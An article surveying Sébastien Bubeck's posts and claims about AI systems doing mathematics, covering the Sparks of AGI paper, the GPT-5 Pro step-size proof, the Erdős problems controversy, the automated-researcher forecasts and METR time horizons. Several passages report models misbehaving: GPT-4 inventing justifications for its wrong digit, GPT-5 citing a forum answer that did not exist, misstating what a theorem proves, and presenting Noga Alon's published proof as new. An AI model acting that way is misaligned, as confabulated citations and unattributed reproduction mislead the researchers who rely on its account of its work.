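# Sébastien Bubeck's posts on X about AGI and AI systems doing mathematics

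## Who Bubeck is and why he treats mathematics as a test of AGI

Sébastien Bubeck (born 1985) is a French-American mathematician and computer scientist at OpenAI. He earned his doctorate at Lille, taught at Princeton for a few years, and then moved to Microsoft Research, where he led the Machine Learning Foundations group and later became a vice president. His academic work is mostly in optimization, the study of how to find the best value of a function quickly, and in the theory of machine learning. With Jean-Yves Audibert, he worked out the best achievable guarantee for the multi-armed bandit problem, a standard model of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. With Mark Sellke, now also at OpenAI, he proved a "law of robustness" that relates the size of a neural network to how smoothly its output varies.

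Bubeck left Microsoft for OpenAI in late 2024 and leads work on mathematics there. He posts on X as @SebastienBubeck, where he had about 79,000 followers in July 2026, and he usually writes about what OpenAI's newest models have proved. He considers this part of his job. In an April 2026 episode of the OpenAI Podcast, *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, he said that as a former mathematician working on frontier AI he tries to educate researchers about how fast things are moving. His posts have led to public quarrels over a proof about step sizes in August 2025, a batch of Erdős problems that October, and the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026. He is also announcing his own employer's results, and some of them come from an internal model, which the company uses but has not released, so outsiders cannot reproduce them.

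Bubeck's posts reflect his view, held in some form since 2023, that progress in mathematics is evidence about progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do, though definitions vary. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet that definition without proving a theorem, so the link to mathematics needs an argument.

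### The "Sparks" paper

In March 2023 Bubeck and thirteen co-authors at Microsoft posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a long paper about an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can then write text. Bubeck and his co-authors argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, still incomplete AGI. They used a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists had endorsed in 1994: a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience.

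Bubeck explained that month on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast (2023) that ordinary benchmarks were little use for testing GPT-4. Most were too easy for it, and the answers might have been in its training data. Google had planted a hidden code in its BIG-Bench test suite so people could detect whether a model had trained on the questions, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code.

So the team made up odd tasks that were unlikely to be online already. The best known was inspired by Bubeck's three-year-old daughter, who loves unicorns. He asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical papers by writing instructions for placing lines and shapes. GPT-4 produced a crude but recognisable unicorn. *A test of artificial intelligence*, Eisenstein's 2023 feature for *Nature*, describes a follow-up in which the researchers altered the code heavily, removed the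 horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back. The model had to work out which shapes made up the head and where the horn belonged, and it succeeded. Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence" of reasoning. The follow-up is the stronger test, because GPT-4 could hardly have memorised code that the team had just scrambled, whereas it might have memorised a drawing.

GPT-4 could solve some Olympiad problems but also failed at very simple things, such as adding two numbers. Bubeck's favourite example on the podcast was the sum 3 × 7 + 21 × 27. He would ask the model which single digit to change so that the total changed in a given way. A person would try one digit after another, but GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random and got it wrong. Because a language model writes each word based on the words before it, GPT-4 then continued from its wrong answer and produced justifications for it. Bubeck attributed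 this to a lack of planning. He also accepted his interviewer's description of GPT-4 as "lowercase" AGI, since it kept no memory from one session to the next and nobody could easily teach it anything new without retraining it. GPT-4 therefore fell well short of the psychologists' definition on "planning" and "learning from experience".

The day after the paper appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a press release "masquerading as science". He mainly objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's architecture nor its training data, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model was reasoning or recalling. Citing the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he added that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data, which would make a test question unreliable soon after anyone tried it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Eisenstein that the experiments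 were "not reproducible", because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had used or how OpenAI had trained it. By August 2023 another researcher, Konstantine Arkoudas, had tested GPT-4 on 21 reasoning problems and concluded from its failures that it could not reason at all.

Marcus and Mitchell were right about access, and Bubeck and his co-authors had conceded part of the point. Roland notes in *Sparks of AGI dazzle computer scientists* that the paper includes a warning that standard test sets are probably in the training data. But the experiments may still have come out as reported even if outsiders cannot repeat them, so the objection leaves the claim unproven but does not support Arkoudas's verdict that it was false.

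What would have settled it? Bubeck had an answer ready in March 2023. The clear frontier that GPT-4 had not crossed, he told Microsoft Research, was producing new knowledge, and the cleanest case would be a theorem that no human knew how to prove. He thought this plausible, without being sure. The attraction is obvious after the argument about training data: a model cannot have memorised a proof that does not exist. (It can, of course, have read or looked up a proof that exists and that the person asking has never heard of. The Erdős posts came to grief on this.)

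He then asked what would follow if GPT-5 proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, using concepts that no human could understand. In his hypothetical, the proof would be written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. He asked whether this would be what mathematicians had wanted, and said such questions might arise soon.

### From mathematics to everything else

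By April 2026 Bubeck had expanded his remark about theorems into a full argument, which he set out on the OpenAI Podcast alongside Ernest Ryu, a former UCLA mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI. He argued that mathematics measures how good the models are, and that training on it should make them better at other things.

Mathematics makes AI progress easy to see because, Bubeck says, a mathematical question is unambiguous and everyone can agree whether the answer is right. There has been a lot of progress. Four years earlier, he was astonished that Minerva, a Google model, could give the line through some points in the plane. Ryu remembers models in early 2025 that could not split a 17-item bill for a camping trip. That summer a model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Ryu then tried an open problem, the 42-year-old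 question of whether Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a well-known optimization method, always converges. He had spent more than 40 hours on it alone without success. With ChatGPT he had a proof after twelve hours over three evenings, though he corrected its mistakes and steered it towards approaches that looked new to him.

Bubeck concedes that checking gets harder at this level. Ryu's example is a plausible 300-page proof by a reputable author, which can take the field years to verify. Lean removes most of that difficulty when someone has written the proof in it, but it checks only that the proof is correct. Most of the arguments over Bubeck's posts have been about whether the result is new and how much of it came from the person using the AI, which Lean can't check.

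The second job takes several steps. Solving a hard problem means thinking for days or weeks, sometimes years, and the thinking must stay consistent because a single mistake invalidates everything that depends on it. A model that can do this must therefore be able to catch and repair its own errors. GPT-4 could not do so in 2023, when it defended its wrong digits, so Bubeck is at least addressing the right fault. Next, he says that OpenAI does nothing very special for mathematics and that its training techniques are general. Some evidence from outside his posts supports this. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses the unreleased OpenAI model that in May 2026 disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. It was an ordinary language model without special training for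 mathematics, and it used no mathematical software.

From this Bubeck concludes that progress in mathematics should carry over to the other sciences. His confidence varies within the episode. At one point he says OpenAI is "hoping" that the habit of self-correction will generalise, and a little later that it has "full expectation" that the same progress will come in all sciences. He draws an analogy with schools, which teach mathematics even to children who will never prove a theorem, because it trains them to think logically. The closest he comes to experimental evidence is in his 2023 interview with Microsoft Research. His group compared a neural network trained only on systems of linear equations with one trained on the equations plus Wikipedia. The first solved systems with three variables, as in its training examples, but failed at four. The second solved systems with four and five.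 This is striking evidence that varied training helps with mathematics, but his 2026 argument depends on mathematical training helping with other subjects, which the experiment didn't test.

One objection to this last step is that models advance faster where a computer can check the answer than on messy, open-ended work. Wiblin considers this the sceptics' strongest argument, and explains that a gap is to be expected because companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this method, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. It works wherever a computer can do the scoring, mainly in code and mathematics. If so, the checkability that makes mathematics a good measure also makes it unrepresentative, because models have been trained most effectively there. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*,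 an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a clear speed-up since the first reasoning models in 2024, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

Bubeck replies in passing that mathematics seems to be ahead partly because progress there is so easy to see. That would mean the other sciences are advancing too, but we lack the tools to detect it.

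The evidence Wiblin collected is mixed. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-defined office tasks from 44 professions, the best models beat human experts about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to the leading model's less than 5% of the time, though these later graders were themselves AI models. Models do much worse on messier work. In a simulated vending-machine business that starts with $500, they ended with around $10,000, up from $1,000 a year before. The test's designers think a good human could make over $60,000. A real café in Stockholm under an AI manager went from $18,000 in the bank to $2,000 in two months. In a test that asks for a month of office work, the leading model finished everything in a task about 3% of the time. Models are improving at all of this, but Wiblin complains that nobody can yet say whether the gap with mathematics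 is closing or widening.

Skill in mathematics seems to carry over only partly to other work, so the models are probably less advanced elsewhere than their mathematics suggests. Running a café is not science, and parts of physics or chemistry are closer to mathematics than café work is. But Bubeck says that hard problems in biology need work in a wet lab, where experiments can't be rushed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

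Even within mathematics, the models are uneven. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt suggests thinking of a model as one mathematician who is quite good at certain problems and quite bad at others. He was speaking before the big results of 2026, which showed that models can do much better in their strong areas than most people expected, but not that their weaknesses are gone.

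### AGI time and the automated researcher

Bubeck prefers to describe progress in "AGI time", the length of human thinking that a model can reproduce. He says that two years before the podcast, models could imitate a school pupil thinking about a problem for a few minutes. In April 2026 he put them at "days slash one week" of a researcher's time. He says the next steps are weeks and then months, but that nobody knows exactly how to get there.

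This measure is informal, because Bubeck doesn't specify the tasks, the success rate or how much human help is allowed. Ryu spent twelve hours with ChatGPT on work that he guessed might otherwise have taken a month, but he was catching the errors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something similar with more care. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days, so Bubeck's "days" in April was plausible, although he was talking about mathematics and METR tests mostly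 software.

METR's number also needs caveats. Wiblin points out that the people who set the human times are new to the code, and that someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. A 50% success rate is also a low bar. By METR's rule of thumb, a model at its 50% horizon always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. METR also keeps running out of long enough tasks. The tasks in the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the organisation had to build longer ones.

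Bubeck says he is not a fan of predictions, but when asked for one, he extends the current trend: a year from now systems will think for weeks, and two years from now they will think for years. He concludes that "in a year, in two years", models could do "more or less everything that human researchers do". He is referring to what OpenAI calls an automated researcher, a model or group of models that works alone for long periods. At present, the user works with ChatGPT as a professor works with a student who brings back a draft, and Bubeck doubts that this arrangement can produce real breakthroughs.

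The measured trend, a doubling every 3.6 months, amounts to about tenfold growth a year. At that rate, if models can do a week's work in April 2026, they would do ten weeks' work in April 2027 and about a hundred weeks' in April 2028, which is almost exactly what Bubeck predicts. OpenAI's own plans are similar. In an interview with Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*), the host recalls its targets as a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

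The forecast's durations are thus less doubtful than its jump from working for a long time to doing "more or less everything", since research includes much that nobody can score automatically, such as deciding what is worth doing. Bubeck says that OpenAI's models already ask questions good enough for people to write papers about, but the systems he mentions are internal. He also wants humans to keep choosing which problems matter, and he stresses that the world needs more scientists, with better training. That is hard to reconcile with models that do nearly everything a researcher does, unless choosing the problems turns out to be most of the job.

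Part of his confidence comes from a debate he took part in at a workshop in late 2024, on whether scaling up language models would help to resolve major open problems in mathematics. By Bubeck's account, about 80% of the people in the room voted no at the start, and by the end the vote was nearer 50–50. He says the no side was "obviously" wrong in hindsight, because eight months later a model was starting to do research-level mathematics.

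The numbers are his recollection, and the story proves less than he wants it to. Eight months later, models were doing research but not yet solving major open problems, which came in 2026. A few minutes after telling the story, he also complains that the debate had the wrong framing, because OpenAI's progress came from a lot of new research and not from scale alone. If that is right, some of those who voted no may have had a point. The room does seem to have misjudged the speed of progress, but Bubeck says that it surprised OpenAI too.

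### Who cites him

As far as one can trace, Bubeck has had little influence on debates about when AGI will arrive, and most of it comes from the word "sparks." *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank RAND, uses the word to frame the whole dispute over whether language models are on the way to general intelligence. Marcus and Mitchell discussed the 2023 paper in order to reject it.

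Bubeck's forecast of 2026 has spread mostly through news items about the podcast. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* repeats his argument and the idea of AGI time without challenging either. Bubeck said that models "could" do "more or less everything", but gentic.news' *OpenAI Agents Now Ask Questions Good Enough for Research Papers* presents this as a timeline for "all tasks", which is a stronger claim. Professional AGI forecasters seem to use other sources. The works that Wiblin lists as discussed in his review include METR's time horizons, several forecasts by independent researchers, essays by the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's announcement about the Erdős conjecture, but nothing by Bubeck. So the mathematical results have entered the debate on timelines more than his argument about what they mean has.

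## The August 2025 claim that GPT-5 Pro proved new mathematics

In March 2023 Bubeck had said that GPT-4 could not produce a new theorem. On 20 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, he opened a thread on X with the words "Claim: gpt-5-pro can prove new interesting mathematics". GPT-5 Pro is the version of the model that reasons longest before it answers. Bubeck had uploaded a recent paper in optimization, his own field, and asked the model to improve the paper's main theorem. After about 17 minutes it returned a better bound with a proof, which he checked himself. Later in the thread he added that human mathematicians had already reached a stronger result.

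People had completely solved the problem months before Bubeck ran his test, but the order of events got muddled as the news spread. An account called VraserX wrote the same day that "GPT-5 just casually did new mathematics", on something "humans had only partially solved". A fairly sober explainer on AllThings.How, which reproduces the post, describes the stronger result as "subsequent human work". HackerNoon's *The Last Human Bastion Fell* celebrated "a theorem, born from silicon, not synapses".

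### The problem

Gradient descent is the basic method for finding the lowest point of a function. It repeatedly moves downhill by the gradient, which is the function's slope at the current point, times a fixed number called the step size η. *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025), the paper that Bubeck uploaded, studies convex (bowl-shaped) functions whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L. For these functions, any step size below 2/L is known to lower the function's value at every step and eventually bring it to its minimum.

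Barzilai and Shamir also asked under what conditions each decrease is no larger than the one before, which nobody had studied as far as they knew. The question matters because people usually stop the method once progress has slowed, so they would stop too early if the function's value stalled and then dropped sharply.

In version 1 of the paper, Barzilai and Shamir proved that the decreases never grow for step sizes up to 1/L, and gave an example where they do grow for any step size between 1.75/L and 2/L. This left the range between 1/L and 1.75/L unresolved. They noted that their example stops working at exactly 1.75/L, which hints at where the true limit might be. GPT-5 Pro proved the property up to 1.5/L. But version 2, with Moslem Zamani added as an author, was already online and had proved it up to 1.75/L, so the range could not be extended further. Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025)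 published the paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that June.

The example is easy to work through by hand. Take L = 1 and let f(x) = x²/2 for x ≤ 1 and f(x) = x − 1/2 for x > 1, a parabola that turns into a straight line on the right. Its minimum is at 0. Start at −1.8, where f is 1.62, and take two steps:

| Step size η | Position after one step | Position after two steps | First decrease | Second decrease |
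|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.90 | −0.45 | 1.215 | 0.304 |
| 1.75 | 1.35 | −0.40 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1.9 | 1.62 | −0.28 | 0.50 | 1.08 |

Each step crosses the minimum. With η = 1.9, the first step lands high on the other side, so f falls by only 0.50. But it lands on the straight part, where the slope is gentler than the parabola's would have been. The next step is therefore shorter, ends close to the minimum and lowers f by 1.08. At η = 1.75, both steps lower f by the same amount.

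### Why 1.5/L is enough

The proof needs one standard fact, Theorem 2.1.5 in Yurii Nesterov's textbook on convex optimization. A convex function lies above each of its tangents, and when its gradient changes at a rate of at most L, the theorem gives a minimum for the gap. For any two points x and y with gradients g(x) and g(y),

f(y) ≥ f(x) + g(x)·(y − x) + |g(x) − g(y)|²/(2L).

Call three successive points x₀, x₁ and x₂ and their gradients g₀, g₁ and g₂. By the definition of gradient descent, x₀ − x₁ = ηg₀ and x₁ − x₂ = ηg₁. Apply the theorem from the middle point x₁ to each of its neighbours:

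First decrease ≥ η g₀·g₁ + |g₀ − g₁|²/(2L)

Second decrease ≤ η |g₁|² − |g₁ − g₂|²/(2L)

Subtract, and drop the term with g₂, which can only help:

First decrease − second decrease ≥ η g₁·(g₀ − g₁) + |g₀ − g₁|²/(2L)

The product g₁·(g₀ − g₁) may be negative, so it needs a lower bound. Adding the theorem to itself with x₀ and x₁ swapped gives η g₀·(g₀ − g₁) ≥ |g₀ − g₁|²/L. Since g₁ is g₀ minus (g₀ − g₁), it follows that η g₁·(g₀ − g₁) ≥ (1/L − η)|g₀ − g₁|². Put this in:

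First decrease − second decrease ≥ (1.5/L − η)|g₀ − g₁|²

The right-hand side is nonnegative if η is at most 1.5/L, and the same argument works for every later pair of steps.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) printed GPT-5 Pro's own proof in full that November. That proof is almost the same. It differs only in the bound on the second decrease, where the model used just the fact that a convex function lies above its tangents, so there was no term with g₂ to drop. Using the same fact for the first decrease as well would give 1/L, the limit in version 1. The improvement from 1/L to 1.5/L therefore comes entirely from replacing that inequality with a sharper one from the same textbook when bounding the first decrease. The proof of 1.75/L in version 2 is harder because it requires weighting several inequalities so that the unwanted terms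 cancel.

### What the result was worth

The proof is correct, and its bound was better than the one in the file Bubeck uploaded. It is less clear whether the result was new. The theorem was not, since anyone who knows that 1.75/L is safe knows that 1.5/L is, but the argument differs from the one in version 2. That difference is also decent evidence that the model hadn't copied, and if it had found version 2, it would presumably have answered 1.75/L. Bubeck read the reasoning traces and reports that the model made no web search.

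Ernest Ryu, who was then at UCLA and worked on this kind of mathematics, wrote on X at the time that an experienced PhD student could work out the proof in a few hours and that GPT-5 was not exceeding human experts. Bubeck and colleagues later gave a similar estimate of hours for some experts and probably a few days for most.

Bubeck wrote only one short prompt, asking for a better step-size condition under the same assumptions, but he also chose the paper knowing that a better condition existed. A researcher reading version 1 in March 2025 could have guessed this from the gap but not known it. AllThings.How also mentions people who repeated the request and got wrong or inconsistent answers. Bubeck says, however, that this was the first paper he tried, so he did not pick one success out of many attempts.

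By November, Bubeck was describing the test more modestly. In the paper, he calls it a "warm-up" meant to see whether GPT-5 could get from version 1 to version 2, and it appears in a chapter headed "Independent rediscovery of known results at the scientific frontier". This description is fairer than "new interesting mathematics" and would have prevented much of the argument in August, though even "rediscovery" is slightly generous because the model covered only two thirds of the gap. Bubeck adds that OpenAI's internal models derived 1.75/L after thinking for a few hours, without seeing version 1. He includes no transcript, and the answer had been public for months by then.

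### Ryu tries it himself

Ryu then used ChatGPT to settle, in twelve hours, a question about Nesterov's accelerated method that really was open. Mathematicians had long known that the method lowers a function's value quickly, but not whether the points it produces converge to a single point. If a function has many lowest points, like a trough with a flat bottom, its value can approach the minimum while the points keep drifting along the trough. *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (Jang and Ryu, 2025) starts with a continuous-time version of the method, in which a number r controls the friction. Earlier proofs of convergence covered r above 3 but not r = 3, the value that corresponds to Nesterov's original method. Jang and Ryu proved convergence for r = 3 and then adapted the proof to the step-by-step method.

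Ryu's proof took much more human work than a 17-minute prompt. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) reports that he went through nearly a dozen approaches. The turning point was the model's suggestion for restructuring the equations. The suggestion was wrong as written, but Ryu saw a useful feature in it, developed that himself and wrote the final proof. He credits the model with several of the key steps, but did not list it as an author because he decided that he had used it as a tool.

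Ryu estimates that the proof could have taken him weeks without the model, but says that this "was never going to happen", because he would have given up after three days. Using the model gave him a reason to keep working on the problem.

He criticized the August result before he joined OpenAI, and by the time he expressed enthusiasm on the podcast with Bubeck, the two were colleagues.

### The four new results

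The November paper has fourteen authors, half of them affiliated with OpenAI, and collects case studies from several sciences. Besides rediscoveries and literature searches, including some on Erdős problems, it contains four new results in mathematics, which it calls "modest in scope but profound in implication". The model's contribution varies a lot among the four.

One is Erdős problem 848, which asks how large a set of whole numbers up to N can be if, for any a and b in the set, ab + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime. The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, because 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is a multiple of 25, and they make up 4% of all whole numbers. Erdős asked whether any set could be larger than this for large N. Wouter van Doorn had observed online that the case where b equals a is enough to limit the set to about 10.5% of the numbers up to N. Mehtaab Sawhney,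 a mathematician at Columbia University, then gave GPT-5 Pro a prompt based on a comment by Stijn Cambie. The model's idea was that a single member of the set with an unexpected remainder tightly limits all the others, which lowers the limit to about 5.5%. The model made numerous errors when it tried to go further, and people completed the proof. If the unexpected member is even, for instance, the limit falls below 3.8%, which is less than the 4% of the known set. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who wrote up the solution, describe it as a key step by GPT-5 "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics".

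Christian Coester of Oxford used GPT-5 on convex body chasing. In this problem, a player must move to stay inside a region that changes without warning, and tries to travel not much further than someone who knew all the changes in advance. When each new region lies inside the last, one natural strategy is to always move to the point in the new region nearest the start. Coester asked whether this strategy performs well, and from a single prompt GPT-5 constructed a case in which it makes the player travel without limit. One step of GPT-5's justification was wrong but easy to repair.

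He also wanted a better lower bound on how badly every strategy must do, and here he supplied the main idea, a line that rotates and changes its pivot. The model at first failed to see the point of it. Later it removed a technical obstacle and proposed splitting a space of d dimensions into separate planes, which raises the bound from √d to roughly 1.11√d. (In three and five dimensions the old bound is still better, because an odd dimension is left over.)

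The third result is an inequality about how often three small shapes can occur inside a tree, a network without loops. Bubeck had worked on the question with Nati Linial in 2013. Bubeck, Sellke and Steven Yin ran GPT-5 inside scaffolding, software that directs a model through a long piece of work. Apart from light editing, the model wrote the entire proof. They first had the model reprove a known inequality, then gave it that proof as a starting point, and they rejected a few wrong proofs. The same scaffolding had made no progress on a few Erdős problems.

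For the remaining result, the same three took a problem posed at the 2012 Conference on Learning Theory. A network grows one node at a time, and each node secretly has an attractiveness of either 1 or some number w. A newcomer tends to link to nodes whose neighbours are attractive. Can you work out w from a single picture of the finished network, without seeing the labels? GPT-5 proved that you can, by counting leaves, the nodes with only one link. In a large network their share approaches

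3(w + 1)² / (2(w + 2)(2w + 1)),

which rises steadily from two thirds at w = 1 towards three quarters as w grows, so each share corresponds to one value of w. Nobody had told the model to look at leaves, and in a related kind of network they would reveal nothing.

The original problem also asked for a guarantee that a moderately sized network is enough. The paper doesn't prove this, though its authors believe their method can. The omission matters because moving from w = 1 to w = 2 changes the share of leaves only from 66.7% to 67.5%, so telling them apart takes a lot of nodes.

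Outsiders can do little to test any of this beyond reading the proofs. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that the work is a series of case studies that lacks both the detail needed to repeat the experiments and any comparison with other approaches. He still thought progress over the previous year had been fast.

### Judging a model by its best output

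On 27 November, a week after the paper, Bubeck returned to the network problem on X and called the solution the "most impressive LLM output" he had seen. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 generates the "most impressive LLM output" yet, says OpenAI researcher*, the model planned the solution, ran a simulation to check its formula and wrote a complete proof. Bubeck said the work took an afternoon and would have taken him about a month. He also proposed judging models by their best output.

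This argument has some merit. A proof is valid no matter how many failures came before it, and a single success refutes the claim that models cannot do such work at all. A mathematician with one hard problem may also get more from a tool that is occasionally brilliant than from one that is reliably mediocre.

A model's best output improves with the number of attempts, even if the model does not. Suppose a model solves 1% of the open problems it tries. Someone who gives it one problem will almost certainly see it fail. A company that gives it a hundred has about a 63% chance of at least one success to post about, and with three hundred the chance is 95%. Without knowing the number of attempts, readers can't distinguish a better model from a more persistent user. Bubeck and colleagues are fairly open about this. They say the network problem was the first they tried from that conference, and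 they mention the failures on Erdős problems, though without an exact count. A post about the best output leaves out the failures. METR's time horizon, with its 50% success rate, is less exciting but would count them.

Checking also takes time, and the month saved is Bubeck's own estimate. The paper reports more difficulty with the network proof than the post does. The scaffolded model gave the main argument but left out details described as routine. When the authors asked GPT-5 for them, it made several false starts. At one point it cited a theorem as proof that a quantity tends to zero, but the theorem shows only that the quantity tends to some limit. After some pushback it produced a correct but needlessly complicated argument, which the authors replaced with a simpler one. All of this went quickly because they already knew this kind of network well. A reader without their training in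 probability could easily have accepted the wrong version.

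## The October 2025 posts about Erdős problems

The November paper's literature searches had already caused Bubeck more trouble than the step-size proof. They concerned problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who included more than a thousand of them in his papers and letters and offered cash prizes for some. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started the Erdős Problems website because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. By the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as "open".

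On Bloom's site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who wrote the chapter on Erdős problems in the paper by Bubeck and colleagues, take it to mean roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched online for a published solution and found none. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem. He later found that a 1976 paper, "On a problem of P. Erdős", had solved it.

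### Who posted what

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney was browsing the site and thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that Sawhney would once have searched Google, but this time he asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution.

Bubeck posted about this on 11 October, or 12 October according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025). He wrote that "GPT-5-pro is superhuman at literature search" and that it had "solved" problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". Sawhney and Sellke then put every open problem on the site to GPT-5. Sellke reported on X that they had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and "significant partial progress" on eleven others. (In the November paper, the eleven became ten and a corrected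 misprint.)

On Friday 17 October, Bubeck cited the ten problems in a new post announcing that science acceleration "has officially begun". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them "open for decades". Both men later deleted these posts.

Weil described the problems as "previously unsolved", which was false. Bubeck's post was ambiguous, because "finding a solution" can mean working it out or looking it up. Reports often confuse the two posts. Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, describes Bubeck's claim as "Solving a whole bunch of unsolved Erdös problems", which is closer to what Weil wrote. The Decoder led with Weil's post at the time, but its article on the 2026 podcast mentions only a misleading tweet by Bubeck.

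### The replies and the retraction

Bloom replied on X the same day that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about. He was not hostile to the searches themselves, and Landymore quotes him in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* as writing, "No need to describe it as something it's not!" Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards", a pun on "hoist by their own petard".

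Bubeck deleted his post the next day and apologised, saying readers had misunderstood him. Marcus did not believe him and said he knew nobody who did. A friend of Marcus's compared the post to telling your girlfriend that you'd "figured out" a problem you had only googled.

The following week, Bubeck explained in a long post that his earlier posts had caused "a lot of unnecessary confusion" and that he was excited about tools that help researchers navigate existing knowledge. He said the line about a problem solved 20 years ago was "obviously meant as tongue-in-cheek", but that the moment required a more serious tone.

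The defence works for the post of 11 October, which mentioned literature search in its first sentence. Nobody could read "solved 20 years ago" as a claim to a new proof. But the complaints were about the post of 17 October, which many people saw on its own. Marcus puts its views at 100,000. Someone who reads that science acceleration has begun because a model helped find solutions to ten Erdős problems will assume the solutions are new, since people don't usually call a literature search a breakthrough. Weil, who ran science at the same company, described the same results as solutions to unsolved problems. Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had done, as The Decoder points out, so he had less excuse for the wording than someone who had misunderstood the result.

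### Problem 1043

Bubeck's explanation went through one example in detail, apparently problem 1043, which also appears in the November paper. The problem concerns the region of the complex plane where |f(z)| is at most 1, for a polynomial f whose leading coefficient is 1. The question is whether there is always a line on which the region's shadow has length 2 or less. For f(z) = z, the region is a disc of radius 1 and all its shadows have length 2, so any line works. For f(z) = z² − 1, it is a figure of eight lying on its side. Its shadow is about 2.83 long on the horizontal axis but only 1 on the vertical axis, so the vertical axis works.

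Erdős and two co-authors asked the question in a 1958 paper with fifteen other problems. Christian Pommerenke solved several of them in a 1961 paper, and answered this one in a passing remark between two theorems. He noted that applying an approximation theorem to the "5-Stern" from his earlier work gives a region whose shadows are all longer than 2.386, which means the answer to Erdős's question is no.

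"5-Stern" is German for a five-pointed star, here five equal spokes meeting at a point. The theorem gives a polynomial whose region follows the star as closely as you like, if the spokes are at most about 1.32 long (the fifth root of 4). At that maximum length, the star's narrowest shadow is 1.32 × (1 + cos 36°), or about 2.387.

An ordinary search would probably have missed this. The number 1043 comes from Bloom's site, so searching for it wouldn't turn up older papers. The remark doesn't restate the question, and most of the proof is in a 1959 paper in German. Even the review of the 1961 paper in MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical literature, doesn't mention the remark. GPT-5 had to recognise that a lower bound for the shadows of a "lemniscate domain" was a counterexample to a question about polynomials. It then translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and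 Sellke could check them.

In another case, GPT-5 supplied an easy step that a search engine wouldn't have. A partial answer to problem 750 requires an infinite network of a certain kind in which, among any m nodes, nearly half have no links to one another. A 1982 paper had built a network in which nearly all of any m nodes can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. GPT-5 found the paper and deduced that the larger group is big enough for the partial answer.

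### Literature search as a use of AI

Sawhney and Sellke used the same prompt for every problem. They gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to search for a solution or partial progress even though the site said "open". They ran many queries in parallel and used GPT-5 to filter the answers. They saw no invented references among the solutions, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress. Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao soon also began posting failed searches to the site, as evidence that a problem was probably still open.

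The same chapter of the paper includes a case that went wrong. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that had interested them for years. After several false arguments, one of which cited a forum answer that didn't exist, it produced an elegant and correct proof. They later found that Noga Alon of Princeton had published exactly the same proof almost three years earlier. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced it without identifying the source, although it could find Alon's paper when they asked again in a new session. Making an old result look new is a more serious problem for science than a badly worded post, because even experts may not notice.

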